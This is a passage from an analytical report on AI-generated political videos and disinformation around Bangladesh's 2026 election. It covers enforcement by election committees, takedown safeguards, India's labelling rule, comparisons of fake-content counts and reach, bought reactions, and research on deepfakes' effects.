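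Prothom Alo listed the steps that followed: the chief election commissioner's televised promise of legal action in December, the meeting with field officials on 23 December, the army's warning on 14 January, and the technology ministry's hotline and email addresses. The ministry did not say how many complaints it had received or what had happened to them.

None of this was action against a particular person or page, so the newspaper's finding was accurate at the time. Its headline, "authorities yet to act", was less accurate, because officials had at least given people somewhere to complain.

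The commission warned about AI content again on 20 January, according to Islam and Abrar. On 21 January its secretary, Akhtar Ahmed, asked the media to help prevent rumours during the vote count, which he expected to be slow. DigiBanglaTech reported on 22 January that it had seen no strict enforcement of the ban on AI content. Its description of the law closely matches Prothom Alo's and contains the same error about clause 16(g), so DigiBanglaTech may have been repeating the newspaper's finding.

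There were more signs of activity in February. Deutsche Welle's *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election, mostly from India* (2026) quotes Mollick saying that the commission was working with Meta and had set up a unit to monitor social media. When the unit found harmful and misleading content, he said, "we instantly announce it as fake information". He gave no figures. The report does not give the unit's start date, so it may have existed before 19 January.

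The EU Election Observation Mission describes what is probably the same operation. A "Law and Order cell" at the commission monitored harmful content in the capital, and local offices did so in the districts. The commission and the interim government's press office regularly published credible corrections. The observers also report that about 200 Facebook posts by the commission drew some 15 million views, but these posts were for informing voters generally and may have included few corrections.

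Officials' main known response was therefore to tell the public that something was false. Sumon Rahman had doubted in August that this would work. He told Dhaka Stream that an official committee would need three or four days to check a post and could debunk at most 20 to 30 per cent of false posts by hand. His figures were informed guesses, and Mollick's word "instantly" suggests that the commission worked faster than Rahman expected. But even a fast correction gave the operator of a page like Uttarbanga Television no reason to stop posting.

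Only TikTok had a formal agreement with the commission; the work with Meta was less formal. Cybersecurity analyst Tanvir Hasan Joha told DigiBanglaTech in January that Bangladesh needed legal agreements with Facebook and YouTube, under which the companies would tell the government who was spreading disinformation. He said nobody had started on this.

### The election committees' cases

Three hundred Electoral Enquiry and Adjudication Committees were responsible for enforcing Article 73A and the code. The commission set them up on 14 December, each with a single judge covering one constituency. The judges could summon people, take evidence under oath and demand documents. They could also recommend that the commission order someone to correct false information. On 9 December, bdnews24.com's *New RPO ordinance revises postal ballot rules, expands judicial powers* (2025) reported a second amendment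 to the Order. The amendment also allowed the judges to hold summary trials, which are quick and follow a simplified procedure, and to send people to prison for breaking the code.

The committees were not idle. The EU Election Observation Mission gives two sets of figures for their work:

| | Figures in the campaign chapter | Official commission data |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | More than 510 violations and disputes | 595 cases investigated |
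| Summary trials | More than 50 | 228 |
| People fined | At least 55 | 294 |
| People sent to prison | Not given | 5 |
| Cases referred to the police | 15 | 11 |

The observers do not explain the difference. The lower figures may come from an earlier stage or from what their own teams heard in the districts. But the official data has fewer referrals to the police, so it can't simply be a later version of the same count.

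Neither set of figures separates out cases involving AI, so some of the 595 may have concerned a fake video. For example, a judge could have fined someone for early canvassing over an AI video that asked for votes. The committees' decisions would show which cases involved AI, but the public could not readily obtain them. The observers recommended making all such decisions available promptly.

Few of the cases are likely to have involved AI. Most concerned breaches of the code such as early canvassing, and the observers write that the committees lacked the technical means and capacity to enforce Article 73A. The judges on the committees even relied on the police and returning officers, the officials in charge of each constituency, for transport, so they were badly placed to find out who ran anonymous pages.

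The design of the committees made this harder. Each judge covered one constituency, which works for loudspeakers or posters, but a Facebook page can have viewers in all 300 constituencies, and its operators may live outside those where it does the most damage. Many people also took their complaints to returning officers or magistrates instead of the committees, whose offices were inside district court buildings and not very visible.

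From 10 to 14 February the commission deployed another 656 judicial magistrates, who held 108 summary trials and sentenced 60 people to prison. The observers do not list the offences. The timing suggests that most of them involved conduct around polling centres, where violence and attempts at unlawful entry peaked on the eve of the vote.

Candidates could also raise AI content in court challenges after the election. By early March, four Jamaat candidates had challenged their constituencies' results in the High Court, and a BNP candidate had challenged a Jamaat winner over alleged irregularities in the campaign, voting and counting. The observers do not say whether the BNP candidate's complaint mentions online content.

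### Takedown requests and their missing safeguards

The government could also ask platforms to remove content under the Cyber Security Ordinance, which took effect on 21 May 2025, according to The Daily Ittefaq's *Govt issues gazette of Cyber Security Ordinance* (2025). The EU Election Observation Mission explains how the process should work. The telecommunications regulator or the government's technology division sends the platform a request, using a standard form set by a new National Cybersecurity Agency. The authorities must get a tribunal's permission within three days of any removal or blocking, and the content must be restored if the tribunal refuses. The government must also publish information about what it has had removed or blocked.

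The law lets officials act quickly in an emergency but requires them to justify their actions to a judge soon afterwards. The observers found that nobody was applying these safeguards. The government published nothing about its takedown requests during the campaign.

The ordinance does not require anyone to notify a person whose post is removed, and it provides no procedure for appeal. The observers also found no published method for assessing removal requests. A page owner whose video was removed could not easily tell whether the government had requested the removal or Facebook had applied its own rules.

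The ordinance allows removal requests over threats to national integrity, security or public order, grounds that fit AI campaign videos poorly. The calls to burn newspaper offices in December 2025 clearly met that test, and officials could have made a reasonable case against the invented army officer. A video of an invented fruit seller who prefers the scales threatens none of these, even if it breaks election law. To get it removed, an official would have had to stretch the meaning of public order or rely on Facebook's own rules.

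The government kept its requests secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it asked Meta to remove any of the videos in Prothom Alo's report, including the one of the man in army uniform.

### The arguments over stricter enforcement

Politicians and election experts mostly wanted the authorities to do more. Abdul Alim, a former member of the electoral reform commission, told Prothom Alo that the Election Commission had the power to act and needed to do so before things got worse. Jamaat's publicity chief, Ehsanul Mahbub Jubair, called the Election Commission's steps unsatisfactory. Journalists and fact-checkers who spoke to Rahman in November had already asked for strict monitoring of platforms and more trained fact-checkers.

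Their case is strong where a video contains a specific false accusation or impersonates a real person. An unenforced law may also be worse than none, because it puts the honest campaigns that obey it at a disadvantage. The EU observers saw poor enforcement across the campaign rules. The commission set strict rules on things like loudspeakers and phones in polling centres, could not enforce them, and then relaxed some after parties objected. The observers thought this weakened the commission's standing.

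One reason for caution about enforcement is that Bangladeshi governments have a record of using speech laws against critics. The Cyber Security Ordinance replaced two earlier laws, one of which the observers call repressive, but they found the ordinance's definitions of prohibited speech still vague enough to misuse. Defamation is also still a crime. On 1 December 2025 Shadik Kayem, the student leader later targeted by the fake tea picture, filed a defamation case against 18 people over Facebook posts, and a satirical platform was among the accused. On 7 February, five days before the vote, the military questioned 21 journalists from the online outlet Bangladesh Times after it published criticism of the army chief.

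Clause 16(g) would give officials with such habits wide discretion. They could call a hostile cartoon "biased" and infer from its hostility that the artist meant to damage a reputation. The video of NCP leaders dancing in lungis is a borderline case, which some viewers would see as a deception about real candidates and others as a joke. An official who favoured the NCP could easily extend a ban on it to every joke about the party.

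Joha's proposal that Facebook should identify people who spread disinformation would help a judge find the maker of the one-armed woman's video, but it would also give the government the names of anonymous critics. Bangladesh's new data protection rules had yet to take full effect, and on 1 February an error on the commission's website exposed the personal data of 14,000 journalists.

Prosecuting makers one at a time is also impractical because it cannot keep up with the volume of fakes. Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury, who runs Digitally Right, told AFP in remarks carried by Deutsche Welle that he was seeing far more fake information than at other times, because free AI tools made sophisticated fakes easier to produce. Sumon Rahman thought the best approach was for parties to restrain their own members, though he added that they rarely did so consistently. Candidates could have publicly asked supporters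 to stop, and Jamaat figures could have declined to share the clips.

These arguments conflict less than they appear to. The most useful enforcement would have been a few quick cases, with published decisions, against large pages over videos containing clear false accusations. That would have given other operators some reason to fear enforcement without requiring judges to rule on videos of monkeys and fruit sellers.

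### India's labelling rule

India took an approach closer to what Barua wanted. In October 2025, before state elections in Bihar, the Election Commission of India told parties and candidates to label AI-generated campaign material. According to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025), the label must cover at least 10 per cent of an image's visible area. Audio clips must carry a spoken notice during the first 10 per cent of their length, and videos need a prominent label at the top of the screen.

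Indian parties must keep records of the AI material they make and take down misleading content from their official channels within three hours of a notice or report, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025).

An official can check most of this without judging anyone's motives, for example by measuring whether a label covers a tenth of the picture. The labels would also be part of the image, so they would remain after a download and appear on Facebook Lite, unlike the "AI info" notices on the Bangladeshi videos.

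But the Indian rule applies to parties and candidates, and its three-hour deadline covers their official channels. The same rule in Bangladesh would have worked well for a campaign's own pages, but it would not have reached an anonymous page that denied any political ties, as Uttarbanga Television did. A combination of the two countries' rules would probably work better than either, because Bangladesh's Article 73A covers more people and India's rule is easier to apply. Enforcing the combined rule against an anonymous page would still require someone to identify its operators.

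### Legal reform after the vote

In April 2026 the EU Election Observation Mission made 19 recommendations, six of them priorities. One priority was to amend the Cyber Security Ordinance to give social media companies binding duties. These could include set procedures for working with the authorities, special measures around elections, openness about how algorithms select content, and regular reports on moderation. The observers also wanted the companies to name contacts in Bangladesh during elections. Separately, they proposed an independent, civilian-led unit of digital safety specialists, fact-checkers and civil society representatives to plan the response to disinformation.

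This would shift part of the burden from individual users to companies, as many other countries have been doing. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) classifies 409 laws, policies and proposals on false and harmful online information from around the world. It finds that rules that punish false statements or the harm they cause are still among the most common, but that since 2023 new rules have focused more on platforms, remedies for victims and marking where content came from. Article 73A belongs mostly to the older, punitive type.

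In the same study, Abbas and colleagues conclude that results depend on institutions' legal powers and on whether they can enforce the rules consistently. Of the measures they recorded, 34 had been repealed, withdrawn or struck down, and courts in India and Mongolia had invalidated rules that let authorities decide what was true. If Bangladesh imposed duties on platforms, judges would not have to trace every page, but somebody would still have to check whether Meta was complying.

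Both Article 73A and the Cyber Security Ordinance began as ordinances, which an interim government can issue without a parliament. Under the constitution, they had to go before the new parliament at its first meeting and would lapse unless it approved them within 30 days. The ban on deceptive AI content was therefore provisional during the election.

On 8 July 2026 the new government's information minister, Zahir Uddin Swapon, told parliament that it had launched two projects against the misuse of AI and deepfakes. BSS's *Govt's launches two projects to tackle AI, deepfake threats* (2026) does not name them or give their budgets, and Swapon did not explain what they would do. He said the government was starting with projects because state institutions were designed for an analogue world and lacked the staff for digital threats. He also mentioned agreements with China to exchange AI experience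 and technology. One of his questioners was a Jamaat lawmaker.

Two weeks later, the Election Commission had drafted a code of conduct for elections to the union parishads, the councils that govern rural areas. The headline of the Daily Observer's *EC prohibits microphones, AI-generated campaign in UP polls* (2026) wrongly suggests a ban on all AI-generated campaigning, the same confusion that arose during the parliamentary campaign. The draft it describes would ban only the malicious use of AI and false, misleading, biased or defamatory AI content posted to mislead voters or damage a reputation, which is nearly the wording of clause 16(g). Ordinary AI-generated campaign material would remain legal.

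The draft would raise the maximum fine from 10,000 to 50,000 taka (about 350 euros), with up to six months in prison, and let the commission cancel a candidacy. Candidates and campaigners would have to give the returning officer their account details before campaigning online. The newspaper mentions no requirement to label AI content and no duties for platforms. It describes a new ban on collecting voters' mobile numbers for payments through services such as bKash, but this would apply to candidates and their supporters, not to fraudsters like those who probably made the fake Rahman family offers.

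## How the cases compare in scale, reach and likely effect

Counts of misleading content around the election range from 72 to 35,600 because researchers counted different things. Global Voices describes 72 fact-checked cases of AI-generated content. The highest figure comes from *Understanding Harmful Digital Narratives and Behaviours ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) by Build Up, a non-profit that works on technology and peacebuilding. It covers misleading posts of every kind and does not count AI content separately. Fact-checks allow the best comparison between AI and older methods. Raso (2026), in *2026 election misinformation trends*, reviewed the fact-checks that nine organisations published between the announcement of the election date and a week after the vote.

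| Study | Period | Platform | How items were selected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubun and Ayon | 14 December to 14 January | Facebook | AI items found on a watchlist of 615 pages, profiles and groups | 97 AI items with 1.6 million engagements in their first 24 hours |
| The Daily Star's wider count, reprinted by Dawn | Mid-December to mid-January | Facebook | Disinformation found on the same watchlist | 220 items, 58 of them AI, with over 2 million engagements in their first 24 hours |
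| EU Election Observation Mission | Around the campaign, exact dates not given | Mainly Facebook and TikTok | AI videos found while monitoring about 900 Facebook pages and 300 TikTok accounts; how the observers picked them is not explained | 173 AI videos with 23 million or 27.8 million views |
| Global Voices | December to February | Not given | Published fact-checks of AI content about parties, politicians and the election | 72 cases |
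| Raso | 11 December to 20 February | Several | Fact-checks by nine organisations, with duplicates merged | 1,185 political claims, 150 involving AI; 528 of the claims concerned the election |
| Activate Rights, as reported by IANS | 11 December to 16 February | Social media, not named | Not given | Describes methods of manipulation, gives no total |
| Build Up | 1 August to 28 February | Facebook, TikTok and X | Political posts sorted by topic | 499,000 posts, of which 35,600 were misleading |

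For the same 173 videos, the EU observers report 23 million views and 478,000 shares in their main text, but about 27.8 million views and nearly 490,000 shares in their annex. They don't explain the difference. The annex figures may have been collected later, although views would then have grown by about a fifth and shares by less than 3 per cent. The safest estimate is between 23 and 28 million views.

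Even the higher figure probably leaves out a lot. Uttarbanga Television's video of a fruit seller, the most-watched invented voter of the campaign, had more than eight million views by January. The observers either missed this video or included it among their 173, in which case it accounted for around a third of the total views.

### Why the counts cannot be added together

Adding the totals would count many videos more than once. The Daily Star's reporters drew their 97 AI items and their 220 disinformation items from the same watchlist in the same month, so the 58 AI items among the 220 probably overlap heavily with the 97. Global Voices' 72 cases and the 60 or so AI claims about the election in Raso's review both come from fact-checks published over nearly the same weeks, so they probably cover many of the same fakes.

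The researchers also used different units. The EU observers found at least 1,000 posts claiming that BNP candidates had assaulted women. Build Up would count each post, while a fact-checker would count a single claim. Several organisations often check the same fake, so the number of fact-checks can exceed the number of claims. In the month covered by The Daily Star's *Disinformation narratives intensify as Feb 12 election nears* (2026), 103 fact-check reports dealt with 89 claims.

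The reach figures are just as hard to combine, because The Daily Star counted engagement in the first 24 hours and the EU observers counted views over a longer time. Engagement can still be roughly converted to views. The EU annex lists 2 million likes, 45,000 comments and nearly 490,000 shares, or one engagement for every 11 views. The video of the woman with one arm had one for every 13. At those rates, the 1.6 million engagements that Bubun and Ayon recorded would correspond to around 20 million views. That is close to the EU total, from barely half as many items.

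Each total also depends on where the researchers looked. Toma found her 70 videos from June 2025 in her own Facebook feed, and Islam and Abrar found their 807 uploads from January on accounts that regularly posted AI videos. The Daily Star watched 615 pages, profiles and groups, but only 19 of them shared any of the 97 AI items. Activate Rights concluded that coordinated manipulation was a "structural feature" of the election, but IANS gives no sample size, so this conclusion cannot be compared with the counts above.

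In several of the studies, false content increased as the vote approached. AI items in The Daily Star's sample rose from 9 in the first week to 33 in the last, and Dismislab's weekly count of election fact-checks rose from 10 to 31 over almost the same weeks. Some of the increase in fact-checks may reflect fact-checkers working harder.

Build Up's *Understanding Digital Narratives and Behaviors Ahead of the 2026 Bangladesh Elections* (2026) reports that misleading posts increased to 4,780 in the first half of February. But they made up only about 4 per cent of the approximately 108,000 posts Build Up classified from that fortnight, compared with 7 per cent over the full seven months, because people were posting much more about the election in general.

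### Why the BNP leads one list and Jamaat another

In The Daily Star's sample, most of the AI content came from accounts that supported Jamaat. In Global Voices' cases, the BNP was by far the most common target. These findings are compatible because the same video can count toward both. For example, a video of an invented shopkeeper accusing the BNP of extortion would be listed under Jamaat by source if a pro-Jamaat page posted it, and under the BNP by target.

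Of the 97 items Bubun and Ayon recorded, pro-Jamaat accounts posted 50, pro-BNP accounts 30 and pro-Awami League accounts 17. Pro-Jamaat accounts posted all 27 items that targeted the BNP, and pro-BNP accounts posted nearly all of the 26 that targeted Jamaat. Many of the other 23 items from pro-Jamaat accounts praised Jamaat, while four-fifths of all items from pro-BNP accounts attacked it.

The make-up of the watchlist may explain why Jamaat's supporters posted more AI items. According to Dawn, 25.6 per cent of the accounts on the watchlist appeared to support Jamaat and 14.5 per cent the BNP, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1. The ratio of their AI items was about 1.7 to 1, so the two sides posted AI content at about the same rate per account watched. Jamaat may have had more such accounts, or the reporters may have found them more easily.

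Global Voices counts 47 cases aimed at the BNP, 13 at Jamaat and 6 at the Awami League. Part of this gap arises because the count relies on fact-checks, which rarely cover fakes that show an invented person, such as a rickshaw puller, praising a party. Global Voices also seems to use "targeting" loosely, since its examples include the flattering picture of Tarique Rahman digging a field and a video of him asking for money. The BNP's Rahmans were the country's most recognisable family, and some people faked them to make money rather than to win votes.

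More than half of the EU observers' 173 videos promoted Jamaat, and a fifth promoted the BNP. This count is the best of the three measures for judging which party stood to gain, because it includes videos favourable to a party that fact-checkers tend to overlook.

### A few pages with most of the audience

Engagement was far more concentrated on a few pages than posts were. Uttarbanga Television's 14 items drew about 64 per cent of all engagement in Bubun and Ayon's sample. Together with Akhi's Story, Haque Television and Jamaat Shibir Supporters, it accounted for 44 per cent of the items and 78 per cent of the engagement. On the other side, one page, Next Insight Network, drew 97 per cent of the engagement with pro-BNP items. One of its videos shows an invented preacher who accuses Jamaat of departing from the Islam practised in Medina.

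The pro-Awami League accounts were active but drew little engagement. Their 17 items received 11,800 engagements in total, an average of fewer than 700 each, compared with about 76,000 for an average Uttarbanga Television video. Dawn reports the same pattern for disinformation of all kinds. Accounts that supported the Awami League posted 78 of the 220 items but drew 5 per cent of the engagement, while pro-Jamaat accounts posted 96 and drew 91 per cent.

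Uttarbanga Television's 14 items drew about three times as much engagement as all 47 items from BNP and Awami League supporters. The number of fakes a side produces is therefore a poor guide to how many people see them, and Meta could have considerably reduced the reach of AI content by acting against that one page.

### AI fakes and ordinary fakes

About 12 per cent of the 528 false election claims in Raso's review involved AI, while 54.5 per cent were graphic cards that looked like news and 30.3 per cent were videos, including old footage with a false description. The categories can overlap, since a forged card may contain an AI-generated picture. Even so, fake news cards were more than four times as common in the review as claims involving AI.

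AI accounted for a larger share of The Daily Star's wider count, at 58 of 220 items (26 per cent). That count included posts whether or not anyone had fact-checked them. Raso's figure probably understates AI's share of the false content in people's feeds, because a video of an invented voter may contain no claim to check. The Daily Star's figure covers only accounts its reporters already suspected, so it may not apply to Facebook as a whole.

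Bubun and Ayon's AI items averaged about 17,000 engagements each, compared with about 9,000 for the 220 disinformation items. The success of one page, Uttarbanga Television, explains this difference at least as well as the use of AI does, because the other 83 AI items averaged only about 7,000.

False claims peaked in the last 48 hours before polling, when the law bans campaigning. Fact-checkers identified 95 false election claims in those two days, about four times the daily rate of the official campaign. Only 11 AI-generated political fakes appeared in the same period, which Raso takes as a sign that people turned to quicker methods. A rumour about seized ballot papers is faster to write than a convincing video is to make. But AI fakes also increased before the vote, to more than double their average of about two a day, though less sharply than other false claims.

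At least two of the AI videos on election day used a tactic from January 2024, falsely showing independent candidates withdrawing and asking people to support a rival. The candidates were Ataur Rahman Khan Angur in Narayanganj-2 and Samiran Dewan in Khagrachhari. Angur appeared to seek votes for the sheaf of paddy, the BNP's symbol. This kind of deception did not require AI, since an ordinary false post claimed that the BNP's Nurul Islam had withdrawn in Barguna-2.

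### What was faked, and with what harm

The fakes in this election are easiest to compare by what their makers invented: a citizen, an official, a statement by a real person or an event. Invented events include AI pictures of enormous rallies and fake scenes of cheating. Newschecker (2026) found that videos shared as proof of illegal voting were either old or AI-generated.

| What is faked | Example | Who stood to gain | How to check it | Documented harm |
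|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen | Fruit seller who criticises the BNP, over 8 million views | Mostly Jamaat | Look for visual faults or a watermark; there is no real person to ask | Some viewers appeared to believe it; no measured effect |
| An official | Man in army uniform, over 1 million views | Jamaat, in most known cases | Ask the army or police whether they made such a statement | None established |
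| A statement by a real person | Zubaida Rahman offering money | Fraudsters | Ask the person, or find the original recording | Some viewers sent money to fraudsters and lost it |
| An event | Shadik Kayem drinking tea with the suspect in Hadi's shooting | Shibir's opponents | Compare with other pictures and witnesses | A false link to a murder; no known attack on Kayem |

The best-documented harm comes from fraud rather than from the most-watched fakes. The Dissent spoke to people who had lost money after commenting on a fake offer from the Rahman family, but nobody has identified a voter who changed sides because of the fruit seller video. This is partly because fraud victims know they have lost money, while voters may not remember which of many videos affected their opinion.

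Fake sexual images of women, like those that forced the student Riya out of several organisations, can also do harm without reaching a large audience. They could keep a woman out of an election even if they changed no voter's mind.

A fake's danger also depends less on how easily someone can check it than on whether a correction arrives before people act. If a fake announces a candidate's withdrawal, a few supporters may act on it before the candidate can deny it, whereas viewers of the fruit seller video had weeks to hear other opinions.

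The worst physical harm connected with online content that winter was the burning of the Prothom Alo and Daily Star offices. It followed posts calling for violence, most of them plain text, which would rank near the bottom if dangers were ranked by how sophisticated the fakes were.

### Did the videos change the result?

Videos that promoted Jamaat reached the most people, but the BNP won by more than 18 percentage points. BNP-leaning accounts had already mocked Jamaat as an "internet bubble party", according to the EU observers. The result does not show that the videos had no effect, or that Jamaat owed its large vote to its online success, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the videos. Jamaat might have received a smaller share than its 31.6 per cent, or the same share.

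AI videos were also a small part of the campaign. The EU observers found that Jamaat and the NCP drew 129 million online views against the BNP's 13 million, and attributed the gap to a well-organised network of influencers and pseudo-media pages. Jamaat would have had a large lead online without any AI. But promoters of the BNP spent more on Meta advertisements, about 332,500 euros compared with 225,200 euros for Jamaat. The view counts probably exclude these advertisements. BNP representatives also appeared 17 times on a leading television talk show, *Rajniti*, and Jamaat's seven times. Many Bangladeshis still get their election news mainly from television.

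Turnout was 59.44 per cent, according to the official figure that Build Up cites, so about 75 million people voted and the BNP's lead was about 14 million votes. If all 27.8 million views in the EU's sample of 173 videos had been of pro-Jamaat videos, each view had come from a different voter, and one viewer in a hundred had switched from the BNP to Jamaat, about 278,000 people would have switched. That would have reduced the BNP's lead by about 556,000 votes, or 4 per cent. The first two assumptions in this rough calculation greatly exaggerate the videos' reach, and the third is only a guess, but even an effect several times larger would have left the BNP far ahead.

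If those voters were spread evenly, about 930 would have switched in each constituency, changing the margin by about 1,850 votes. Raso reports that 22 constituencies had margins below 5,000 votes. Jamaat and its allies won 11 of them, and the BNP and its allies won nine. A shift of this size could have decided some of the closest seats, but there is no evidence that it did. Public view counts don't show where viewers live, and they include people abroad and people too young to vote.

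The effect of disinformation depends as much on who sees it as on how many people do. In remarks to The Daily Star that Dawn reprinted, FactWatch's founding editor, Sumon Rahman, said disinformation is aimed mainly at swing voters, while it confirms what decided voters already believe. If most of the fruit seller's eight million views came from Jamaat supporters, they may not have won the party any new votes, though they could have encouraged some supporters to vote.

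Build Up argues from the peaceful election day that online discussion poorly reflected public feeling, because a small number of highly active, politically motivated accounts drove it. This is plausible and fits the concentration of engagement on a few pages. But a peaceful election day is weak evidence about persuasion, since people can vote peacefully for a party they chose because of a fake video.

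False content could also have made the result harder to accept. On election day, forged news cards showed invented exit polls with Jamaat far ahead, including a 61 to 33 per cent lead over the BNP in Thakurgaon-1. Afterwards, posts claimed that rigging had cost Jamaat 53 seats, each by fewer than 5,000 votes. By Raso's figure, there were only 22 such constituencies, so the claim could not be true. Someone who had seen months of invented voters and false surveys might still have believed it. The EU observers reported that the outcome was widely accepted, so any such effect was limited.

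### Comments and bought reactions

The comments under the videos are the most direct evidence that anyone believed them. Rabbi and other reporters found viewers who praised or blessed invented speakers, and some who pointed out that the speakers were AI-generated. Bubun and Ayon looked at a video of a supposed Hindu saying that Hindus will vote for Jamaat, which had 2,700 comments. One user wrote "Alhamdulillah Bhalo", roughly "Praise God, good", and another wrote "AI Video". Most of the comments were positive, but many seemed to come from bots.

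A party supporter who knew the man was fake could also have written "Praise God, good", so such comments are hard to interpret. Mohamed (2025) had the same difficulty in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, a study of comments on political recordings in Sudan. In 106 of the most-liked comments on an AI-generated recording of the army chief, 82 per cent expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons had to do with AI. Commenters much more often attacked the journalist who had posted the recording or defended the army.

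The Daily Star's investigation of bought reactions, reprinted in The Star, shows how cheap it is to imitate public enthusiasm. Sellers typically charged 120 to 200 taka per thousand reactions, and some delivered 1,000 within a minute. The reporters bought nearly 30,000 over two days, paying as little as 100 taka per thousand in bulk. At the typical prices, buying all 55,000 reactions to the video of the woman with one arm would have cost 6,600 to 11,000 taka, or about 46 to 77 euros. Reactions from accounts with Bangladeshi names cost more and took longer to arrive, but those accounts were hard to recognise as fake because they had photographs and active timelines.

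The reporters also looked for bots in 885,811 reactions to 263 political posts. At least 19,708, or 2.2 per cent, came from profiles with clear signs of being bots. The share varied greatly between posts, and under one activist's post about one in five of the 8,500 "haha" reactions came from suspicious profiles. The investigation makes the suspicion about the comments more plausible but does not confirm it, because the reporters counted reactions rather than comments and looked at ordinary political posts rather than AI videos.

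The EU observers thought the 478,000 shares of the 173 videos they examined might be a sign of artificial amplification. The videos had about one share for every 48 views, almost exactly the same rate as the video of the woman with one arm. Either fake accounts boosted both, or this rate is normal for emotional political clips. Telling which would require comparing them with genuine videos on the same subjects, and the observers don't report doing so.

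Bots make the comments weaker evidence that viewers believed the videos, but many thousands of people could still have taken a clip with a few hundred fake comments to be real. The fake comments may even have helped convince them, since a viewer who is unsure about a speaker can see what looks like everyone else thanking him.

### What the experiments can say about Bangladesh

No published experiment has tested short AI-generated videos on Bangladeshi voters, so the best evidence comes from other countries. In the closest experiments, Hameleers and colleagues tested deepfakes of politicians, and Wack and Parry tested AI-generated supporters in South Africa.

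The experiment by Hameleers and colleagues applies best to fakes of real politicians, such as the one of the NCP leaders dancing shirtless. It applies less to the fruit seller, because he had no reputation to damage and attacked a whole party, about which most voters already had a firm opinion. Most of the effect in that experiment faded within a week. The video of the woman with one arm appeared 33 days before the vote, but Uttarbanga Television posted a new clip almost every day, so a regular viewer would have seen the message again before the effect faded.

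The South African speakers are much more like Jamaat's invented Hindus. Wack and Parry found no clear gain in support, but their 875 participants were divided among several versions of the advertisement, so they could easily have missed an effect of one or two percentage points. An effect that small would hardly matter to a party hoping for a landslide, but it could decide a seat with a margin of 1,000 votes. Neither experiment recorded how anyone voted.

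Both experiments probably miss an effect that builds up over many videos. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. The Taiwanese participants saw deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common an opinion appears to be. A viewer who sees dozens of invented Hindus supporting Jamaat might conclude that Hindus are moving towards the party, even though a single one would seem an oddity. An experiment in which each participant watches one clip cannot test this.

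Daepp and colleagues also found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. Bangladesh's anonymous pages had little reputation to lose and no realistic fear of prosecution. AI may therefore have had a greater deceptive effect in Bangladesh than these interviews suggest it had in India.

### Real pictures dismissed as AI

AI fakes can also lead people to reject genuine material. The clearest Bangladeshi case is the photograph of Deputy Commissioner Masud Alam grabbing a student's face, which the police wrongly called AI-generated in August 2025. Islam could refute them because several photographers had captured the scene. Someone with only a single phone video of the incident would have found it much harder to prove that the video was genuine.

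That happened before the campaign and involved a photograph. Fact-checkers do not appear to have documented a case during the campaign in which a party dismissed genuine footage as AI. The closest parallel is a post on the verified X account of Jamaat's leader, Shafiqur Rahman, which caused outrage and campus protests because critics said it demeaned women's leadership. Chatham House reports only that Jamaat claimed hackers had used malware of Indian origin to break into its top leaders' accounts, whereas Global Voices reports the hacking as fact. If the claim was false, Jamaat was disowning a genuine statement, as a politician might do by calling a real recording a deepfake.

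Such denials don't always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said AI had generated a leaked recording of him, although the recording was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement, and only 1.9 per cent accepted his explanation. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet imitate three people talking over one another with private jokes and local slang. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Others disliked Ardol, so a more popular politician might have had more success.

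Supporters may also dismiss real evidence without a politician prompting them. Build Up found 13,600 posts that used accusations of "fake news" or propaganda to discredit opponents. It does not report how many of the accusations were justified, and few may have concerned AI. Less partisan viewers can have doubts too. Durham University's *2026 Bangladeshi elections and information bombs* (2026) describes its writer briefly wondering whether two uplifting videos about the election were real or AI-generated.

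The real people whom the invented voters imitate may have the most to lose from this kind of doubt. For months, AI-generated videos showed street sellers and shopkeepers accusing BNP men of extortion. If a real fruit seller now films himself making the same complaint, a local party leader can say the video is AI-generated, and viewers who remember the fakes have some reason to believe the leader.
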